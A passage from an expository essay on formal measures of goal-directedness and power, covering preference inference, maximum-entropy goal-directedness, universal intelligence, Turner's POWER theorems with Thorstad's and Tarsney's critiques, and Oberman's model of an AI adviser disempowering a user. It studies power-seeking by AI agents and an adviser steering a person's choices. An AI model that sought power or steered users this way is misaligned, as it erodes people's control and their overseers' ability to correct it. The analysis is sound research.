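The Boltzmann rule at least assumes that a process chooses better outcomes more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how little we can infer without an assumption of this kind. They describe a person by two things:

- A reward function gives a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation, and represents what she wants.
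- A planner turns any reward function into a policy, which states what she does in each situation. It includes all her skill, biases and mistakes.

Suppose an observer knows a person's entire policy and her environment, and wants to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy, which proves the theorem.

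The arbitrary zero and unit of a reward function don't matter here, because changing them leaves the preferences the same. Other ambiguities disappear if we can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe may remain, because the planner can account for any behaviour in any environment.

A poker example shows how the same action can fit opposite preferences. Alice is playing against Bob and holds a strong full house. Only four tens would beat it, which is an unlikely hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his behaviour that he holds the four tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. If Bob turns out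 to have a weaker hand, Alice's call succeeds if she wanted the money and fails if she wanted Bob.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that Alice's reasoning could settle the question. If she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when her chances are good, she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when her chances are poor, she wants Bob. To tell these apart, we have to know what the steps in her reasoning refer to, which is much harder with a brain than with a program whose variables have helpful names. We could also watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting her play would again require assumptions about how people pursue what they want.

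### Why simple explanations do not help

A planner that ignores its input seems contrived, so we might hope to exclude it by favouring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of both the planner and the reward function. They consider three contrived pairs, each of which fits the policy perfectly:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward function that is 0 everywhere
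- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

The middle pair is the trivial utility function again. All three pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation that fits. Applying a planner to a reward function recovers the policy whenever the pair fits, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Given the policy, we can construct each contrived pair with a few extra lines of code.

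We can also reverse both parts of a sensible explanation. The new reward function is the negative of the old one, and the new planner does with any reward function what the old planner did with its negative. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the extra code is again very short. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to tell whether a person is good at getting what she wants or equally good at getting the opposite.

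The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character "0", but only by deciding beforehand which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of complexity:

- Taking the program's running time into account doesn't exclude the planner that ignores rewards, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself.
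- Penalising only the reward function doesn't exclude a reward that is 0 everywhere, and penalising only the planner doesn't exclude one that just takes the highest immediate reward.
- Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but we can combine two of them by using one in half of all situations and the other in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the contrived ones. For example, it would have to state how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for something, and why the effect appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify which choices are irrational, and people disagree about that in Allais's problem. They give evidence for this conjecture but do not prove it. Even if it is wrong, the sensible explanation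 would be only about as simple as its own reverse, so we would still need another reason to choose between them.

Yudkowsky's test is still useful for prediction. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the whole policy and has nothing left to predict, but someone who has watched a process for twenty days wants to predict its next choice. She does much better to describe its past choices with a ranking, which takes 15.3 bits, than with a list, which takes 88.8. However, her message would be almost the same length if she reversed the ranking and said that the process always takes the worst option. The test can show that a ranking is useful for prediction, but she gets the ranking's direction by assuming that processes tend towards what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative because observation alone can't establish it. They think people must share many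 such assumptions to agree as often as they do about one another's motives.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and three colleagues, derives a measure from one such assumption. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. To measure how much a utility function helps, they need to know what behaviour it predicts, and they use the principle of maximum entropy to work this out. For each expected utility that the system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume as little as possible beyond the goal. These policies cover every level of competence, because an agent can pursue a goal badly.

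Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, compares the best of these predictions with a prediction that all options are equally likely. For a single decision with n options, the score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over m of Eπ[log m(d) − log(1/n)],

where m ranges over the maximum-entropy policies, d is the option that the system takes, and Eπ is the average when the system follows π. With several decisions, we add up the terms. For a single decision, each m is a Boltzmann policy, which favours options by a factor of e^β for every unit of expected utility. Here β plays the role of k, but it can also be negative.

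MacDermott and his colleagues use the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it −1. The best prediction also gives the mouse a 0.8 probability of moving towards the cheese, which requires e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln(1/2) = −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

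Changing the zero or the unit of utility doesn't affect the score, because it doesn't change the set of maximum-entropy policies. If we double the utilities, the best β halves. With a simpler method that always used β = 1, the score would depend on the unit. Doubling the utilities would raise the perfect mouse's average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, so she would appear more goal-directed. For the mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time, the average would fall from −0.53 to −0.82, so she would appear less goal-directed.

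The score is 0 for a system that chooses at random or can't affect what the utility function depends on. It reaches its maximum, the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision, when the system follows a uniquely best policy. A rock has only one option, and log 1 is 0, so it scores 0 under any utility function.

A uniquely worst policy also gets the maximum score, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit. This is a simple case of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal. The score shows that the mouse's behaviour has something to do with cheese, but not whether she wants it. MacDermott and his colleagues note that we could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. That would be reasonable if we already knew what the mouse wanted, but we couldn't use it to find out.

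### When the goal is unknown

If we don't know the utility function, we can choose a set of candidates and take the highest score that any of them gives. But if the set includes utility functions that depend on the system's own actions, any deterministic behaviour gets the maximum score, which makes the measure trivial. MacDermott and his colleagues therefore define the candidates over chosen target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful.

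The method also has trouble separating ends from means. If a system's decisions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week. MacDermott and his colleagues regard this as convenient, since we can find evidence of a goal without looking far into the future. But it also means a high score for a target doesn't show that the system values that target for its own sake.

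Both versions were tested in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row, and a wind sometimes pushes it upwards. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for falling off the cliff, and loses 1 for every other square. For the unknown-utility version, a small neural network was trained to find the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

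In one experiment, the agent acted optimally except that it took a random action with some fixed probability. As this probability rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.9, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20 and then 0.008. The unknown-utility score fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then 0.091. In the other experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but MacDermott and his colleagues made its task easier by extending the goal over more squares:

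| Number of goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score with unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The paper reports that the score for the true reward fell as the task became easier. This is true overall, although the score rose slightly at the last step. The paper explains the fall by noting that more policies do well at an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The unknown-utility score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true one does. The best-scoring account of what this agent wants is therefore narrower than the goal it was actually pursuing.

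The scores in the last column are lower bounds, because the search for a utility function can miss the best one. With a single goal square, the search reached a score of 34.3. The true reward is also a function of the squares and has a score of 37.8, so a perfect search would have reached at least that.

### Consistent choices and effective choices

When the utility function is known and the process makes a single choice, MEG is closely related to a measure of success. The best-fitting Boltzmann policy has the same expected utility as the process's policy, and MEG is the KL divergence of that Boltzmann policy from random choice. This is the reversed form of Garrabrant's measure, with random choice as the baseline. A process that can choose directly between our eight outcomes and always chooses X6 therefore scores 1.01 bits on both measures.

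The two measures differ when actions don't determine outcomes, because MEG compares distributions over actions. Suppose a mouse has two buttons. One gives her cheese with probability 0.501, and the other with probability 0.499. If she always presses the better button, her MEG score is 1 bit, the same as for the mouse that always gets the cheese. But she has raised her chance of cheese only from 0.5 to 0.501, so her score on the reversed form of Garrabrant's measure, applied to outcomes, is about three millionths of a bit.

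MacDermott and his colleagues interpret their score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random. On that interpretation, 1 bit is right for both mice, since each always makes the better of two choices. The mouse with two buttons may want cheese as much as any mouse could and always choose perfectly, but she has almost no power to get it. The interpretation also explains why the score depends on what we measure. If a system pursues something that we didn't include among the target variables, its score may be low, but this shows only that we lack evidence. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if they act differently at the start and end up in different surroundings.

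## Power as the ability to serve many different goals

A powerful process can score low on every measure of success if its goals are modest. The AI that only wanted a coin not to land heads could score about 1 bit, even though it was able to build a Dyson sphere. To measure that ability, we have to ask how well the AI could have served other goals. The two best-known ways to do this both take an average over goals, one for an agent and the other for a position that an agent might occupy.

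### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, so the environment determines the goal through the rewards it gives. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing how many land heads. Always guessing one is best if the coins are fair, but a good agent would also notice if they were biased.

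An agent's total reward depends on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 they are 900 and 936. We could make later rewards count for less, but we would have to choose how much less. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The definition of each environment then determines how much early and late rewards matter.

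If V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, the universal intelligence of π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor. An agent can't know which environment it is in, and they think an intelligent one will expect the simplest that fits what it has observed.

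The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. A very complex environment can still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. A good result also doesn't always show intelligence. In another of their examples, someone points to a row of ten-dollar notes one at a time and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note after each "Yes". The player doesn't know that saying "Yes" in the thirteenth round will get him shot. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive, while an intelligent player would say "Yes" and die. A measure of success would rate the survivor higher. Universal intelligence puts most of the weight on simpler environments, where following the pattern is rewarded.

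Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess computer, scores very low because it can do only one thing. Suppose the shortest description of chess takes 20 bits, and that of a much simpler game takes 3. A perfect chess player that earns nothing elsewhere scores 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth. An agent that earns half the reward in the simple game and nothing at chess scores half of 2⁻³, or 0.0625, which is 65,536 times as much.

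As before, the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter expect the difference to be small for reasonable machines, but even a 10-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. We could design a machine on which chess has a one-bit program. Chess would then have half the total weight, and a perfect chess player would score at least as high as any agent that earned nothing at chess.

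*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial". It treats universal intelligence as one of a large class of measures, each defined by a set of non-negative weights on environments. Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's version exactly, because no program can find K for every environment.

### Average value over possible rewards

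Universal intelligence measures an agent's performance across every possible environment, so it leaves out the advantages of the agent's actual position, such as the foolish king's throne. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead fix the environment and the agent's position in it, assume that the agent will act as well as possible, and vary the goal.

Their setting is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, and the agent chooses an action in each. The chances of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function R gives every state a reward, and a reward t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its full amount, where γ is between 0 and 1. The optimal value V*(R, s) is the highest expected total that the agent can collect from state s. Turner and colleagues define the power of s, which they write in capitals,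 as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(R, s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step, so the result stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the agent's first action takes it to an end state, where it remains for ever. An end state with reward r is then worth γ·r/(1 − γ) in total, and the factor reduces this to r. POWER is therefore the average reward of the best end state within reach. If the rewards are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a single reachable end state gives a POWER of 0.5. With three, the chance that all of them have rewards below r is r³, so the best one averages

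∫ (1 − r³) dr = 3/4,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. In general, n end states give n/(n + 1). The machine that can produce only X7 has a POWER of 0.5, and the panel with eight buttons has 8/9, or about 0.89. This is the difference that no measure of success could register when the owner wanted X7.

POWER also depends on how patient the agent is. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner gives the example of an agent that can either eat candy or wait, and after waiting can choose between chocolate and a hug. Waiting has its own reward. If γ is close to 0, only the next step matters, and the agent has two options, for a POWER of 2/3. If γ is close to 1, nearly all the reward comes from where the agent ends up, so it effectively has three options and a POWER of 3/4.

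### A common scale for different goals

These averages add up the utilities of agents with different goals, but preferences don't give those utilities a common unit. Suppose one machine makes only tea and another only coffee, and half of the possible users want tea while the other half want coffee. If each user assigns 1 to the drink she wants and 0 to the other, both machines have an average value of 0.5. We can rewrite the coffee drinkers' utilities as 0 and 10 without changing anyone's preferences. The tea machine still averages 0.5, but the coffee machine now averages 5.

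Adding a constant to one group's utilities does less harm, because it raises both machines' averages by the same amount and so can't change their ranking. Multiplying the coffee drinkers' utilities by ten affects the ranking in the same way as making them ten times as common. Choosing a scale for each goal and choosing its probability are therefore one choice, since the ranking depends only on the product of the two. Likewise, in universal intelligence, halving all the rewards in an environment has the same effect as halving its weight.

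Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward still leaves this freedom. An environment whose total reward can reach 1 and one whose total reward can reach only 0.01 can pose the same task, but with the same weight, the second can add only a hundredth as much to the score. Drawing rewards independently between 0 and 1 also involves a choice. Some reward functions drawn this way have all their rewards close together, so they barely affect the differences between positions. Yet an agent with such rewards may have the same preferences as one whose rewards are far apart.

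We could instead rescale every reward function to run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. In a world with exactly three end states, being able to reach all of them then has a value of 1 instead of 0.75, while being able to reach only one still has a value of 0.5. This rescaling doesn't change the ranking of positions for uniform draws, but it can for other distributions. It is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't follow from the preferences themselves.

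### Counting relabelled goals

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution. If we are certain that the agent gets a reward only in the state where it is shut down, that state has the highest POWER. This seems wrong for a measure of range, because a shut-down agent can't do anything.

Turner and colleagues consider every way of relabelling the states. Suppose one action leads to shutdown and another leads to a room with three end states, and that exactly one of the four end states has a reward of 1. If that state is shutdown, then shutdown has a POWER of 1 and the room has 0. In the other three cases, the room has more POWER. More generally, suppose that the futures available from state s include a relabelled copy of those available from s′. They prove that, whatever distribution we start with, at least as many of its relabellings give s more POWER as give s′ more.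 We can then say that s has more POWER for "most" distributions without choosing one of them.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) questions why relabellings should matter. An agent that is unsure of its reward function has already included that uncertainty in its own distribution, so it has no reason to care what it would have done with the labels exchanged. Counting relabellings matters only if the person or process that gave the agent its goals could easily have given it the relabelled ones. Thorstad imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most relabellings of the true moral values favour something other than helping, but this is no reason to expect a fairly moral agent to harm her.

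The objection is mainly to predictions about what AI systems will do. It is weaker against a definition of range, which is supposed to cover goals the agent doesn't have. But Thorstad also notes that the theorems are compatible with an agent "seeking power" by shutting itself down, if it values shutdown most. If we know the agent's goal and use it alone as the distribution, POWER measures the best success available for that goal rather than range.

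Another of his objections also applies to range. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states with independent uniform rewards, we have only divided one kind of inactivity into ten, but a patient agent that enters it has a POWER of 10/11, or about 0.91, compared with 0.5 for a single shutdown state and 0.75 for the room. The chance that entering is optimal also rises, from 1/4 to 10/13.

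We could reply that no sensible agent would care which sheep it counts. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it means that the ten rewards aren't independent. We would then need to know something about what agents value before we could count their options, and relabelling was appealing because it seemed to make this unnecessary. The number-printing program had a similar problem, since its score rose when the printer allowed more digits.

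In a note he later added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because, he says, it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. His criticism concerns how people might apply POWER to real AI systems.

### Rankings that need no average

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, examines how far we can rank positions by power while assuming almost nothing about goals. In his setting, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery over those outcomes. A position is a point in the tree, and we compare positions by the set of lotteries the agent can still bring about from each.

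To represent ignorance about the agent's goal, Tarsney imagines a "random agent", which maximises the expected value of a randomly drawn utility function. He makes three assumptions about the draw:

- It favours no outcome over another, so exchanging the utilities of two outcomes leaves the probabilities the same.
- It doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions.
- It has no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

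He then offers four definitions of what it means for position A to give more power than position B:

| Definition | A gives more power than B if | Given the choice, a random agent is |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | every lottery B offers lies strictly inside the set that A offers | almost certain to choose A |
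| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after we relabel the outcomes in B | at least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after we relabel the outcomes in B | more likely to choose A |

By inclusion, the eight-button panel gives more power than the machine, because one of its buttons also produces X7. But an owner whose favourite is X7 is indifferent between the two, so inclusion doesn't guarantee that she will choose the panel. Interiority can guarantee a strict preference, because if a lottery lies strictly inside A's set, A also lets the agent move a little probability from any outcome that has some to any other. An agent who isn't indifferent between all outcomes can use this to do slightly better, and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get from B to A.

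Relabelling lets us compare positions that have no lotteries in common. A panel with buttons for X0, X1 and X2 gives more power than the machine by permuted inclusion, because relabelling X7 as X0 turns the machine into one of the panel's buttons. But agents aren't always more likely to choose the larger set. Suppose B offers only the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) over three outcomes, while A offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns B's lottery into one of A's, so A gives more power. But agents choose B if they prefer the first outcome to the second, and A if they prefer the second, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either.

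None of the four definitions requires a common unit or a particular distribution of goals, but as a result they leave many pairs of positions unranked. Inclusion and interiority in particular will rarely apply to real choices, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

### A veto and a boost

Tarsney proves that this incompleteness is unavoidable if power is to predict what random agents choose. His proof uses two positions, which we can call a veto and a boost. A veto lets the agent remove one outcome, leaving the others equally likely, while a boost lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With three outcomes, a veto leaves two with a probability of 1/2 each, and a boost gives the chosen outcome a probability of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each.

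| Utilities of the three outcomes | Expected utility with a veto | Expected utility with a boost |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 (the agent shuns one outcome) | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0, 0, 1 (the agent seeks one outcome) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0, 1/3, 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An agent that only wants to avoid the worst outcome should choose the veto, and an agent that only wants to achieve the best one should choose the boost. If the middle outcome has a utility of m on a scale from 0 to 1, the veto has an expected utility of (1 + m)/2 and the boost has (3 + m)/5, so the veto is better exactly when m is greater than 1/3. We can't infer the agent's choice from its ranking of the outcomes alone, because neither lottery dominates the other. The boost gives a higher chance of the best outcome, while the veto gives a higher chance of at least the middle one.

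Any complete ranking of positions by power must rank the veto at least as high as the boost, or the boost at least as high as the veto. In the first case, we can draw utility functions that nearly always resemble 0, 0, 1, with the top outcome chosen at random. Such a draw can satisfy all three of Tarsney's assumptions, and a random agent will almost certainly choose the boost. In the second case, we draw functions that resemble 0, 1, 1 instead. Either way, the agent will probably choose a position that is ranked no higher than the other. The argument also works for any larger number of outcomes. With eight, agents that shun one outcome get an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 0.9 from the boost, while agents that seek one outcome get about 0.14 from the veto and 0.3 from the boost.

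The theorem is compatible with a numerical measure that ranks every position, and Tarsney describes one. It takes the highest probability that the agent could give to each set of outcomes, then averages over all the sets. This gives the veto about 0.69 and the boost 0.65. But the average treats every set as equally important, which is the same as calculating POWER when a fair coin decides whether each outcome has a reward of 1 or 0. If the coin is biased and gives a reward of 1 less than a third of the time, the boost has more POWER than the veto. With independent uniform rewards, the veto is ahead again, by 0.625 to 0.6. A different and equally permissible distribution may therefore reverse the ranking.

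The scale of the utilities can also change whether the veto or the boost ranks higher. If half of all agents want to avoid one outcome and half want to reach one, the veto averages 0.75 and the boost 0.7. If we then multiply the second group's utilities by three, which leaves their preferences the same, the veto averages 1.25 and the boost 1.3. Tarsney avoids arbitrary scales by assuming that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, but this doesn't settle how often m is above 1/3. He concludes that any notion of power derived from first principles, without information about how the agents get their goals, must be incomplete or fail to predict their choices.

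### Near-absolute power

The ranking becomes much clearer near the top. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no position can be better for it than absolute power, because it can choose its favourite outcome. In the ranking by inclusion, absolute power is above every position that lacks it.

Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but expected utility changes only slightly when the available lotteries change slightly. An agent that can bring about any outcome with a probability of at least 0.99 can get at least 99 per cent of the way from the utility of its worst outcome to that of its best. This holds for every agent without a common unit of utility, because we measure each agent's distance on its own scale.

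Near-absolute power isn't best for every agent, however. Suppose an agent can choose any of three outcomes but has a 1 per cent chance of getting one of the other two at random. If it only wants to avoid one outcome, it succeeds with probability 0.995, while a perfect veto would guarantee success. This loss of 0.005 is small compared with the 0.49 that an agent seeking a single outcome would gain by exchanging the veto for near-absolute power.

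Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence on power is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like ours. Even the most powerful people today can't get close to it, and pursuing power usually carries risks and rules out some desirable options, such as a quiet private life.

His definition allows several people to have absolute power over the same outcome at once, so power need not involve rivalry. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so deferential that any of them could get different toppings just by suggesting them. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, but only because the others would defer. This suggests asking how much each could still secure if the others were less obliging.

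### A guaranteed value for every goal

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks a question of this kind about someone who takes advice from an AI system. In his model, the person follows the advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise acts on a plan of her own. For each utility function u, he finds the highest expected value that she can guarantee whatever messages the adviser sends:

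W(u) = max over her plans, min over the adviser's messages, of her expected value under u.

Her plan can't depend on the messages. Oberman defines her power as the family of these values, one for every utility function u. One position gives at least as much power as another if its guaranteed value is at least as high for every u.

Each comparison uses a single utility function, so we never have to add one agent's utilities to another's or decide how likely each goal is. Changing the zero or unit of u changes both sides of a comparison in the same way. Oberman chose this definition because he regards the distribution over rewards as the known weak point of theorems like Turner's. But the ordering is again only partial. The veto is ahead for some utility functions and the boost for others, so neither gives more power. Oberman's example compares a wealthy person who can't leave the house with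 a poor person who can go anywhere.

A partial ordering is sometimes enough to show that a person hasn't gained power, even if we don't agree on how to measure power. Suppose the adviser can recommend anything that the person could do on her own. Oberman proves that when ε rises, her guaranteed value doesn't rise for any utility function. Any number that respects his ordering must then fall or stay the same, including an average over utility functions with any choice of weights and scales.

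In his simplest example, the person repeatedly chooses between a hard task, which she values at 1, and an easy one, which she values at 0. If she follows the adviser 30 per cent of the time, she can guarantee only 0.7 per round, because the adviser might always recommend the easy task. If she valued the easy task at 0.9 instead, she could guarantee 0.97. If she valued the easy task at 1 and the hard one at 0, she could again guarantee 0.7.

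Oberman also requires a measure of power to reflect the ability to change outcomes, not how good the available outcomes already are. POWER fails this test because a state with no choices can have the highest POWER if the distribution favours it. A single guaranteed value also fails. The machine that can only produce X7 guarantees 7 to an owner with the usual utilities, although she has no control over what it makes. Only the other members of the family show how limited the machine is, because the machine guarantees 0 to an owner with the reverse preferences.

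Oberman expresses the person's loss as a single number, using the utility function the person had before meeting the adviser. The loss is the value she could originally have achieved alone, minus the value she can now expect given what the adviser actually does. It measures success and can be negative if the advice helps, but her power can fall even then. For example, if the adviser always recommends the hard task, she gets the full value of 1 in every round, but the value she can guarantee is still 0.7, because the adviser could start recommending the easy task at any time.
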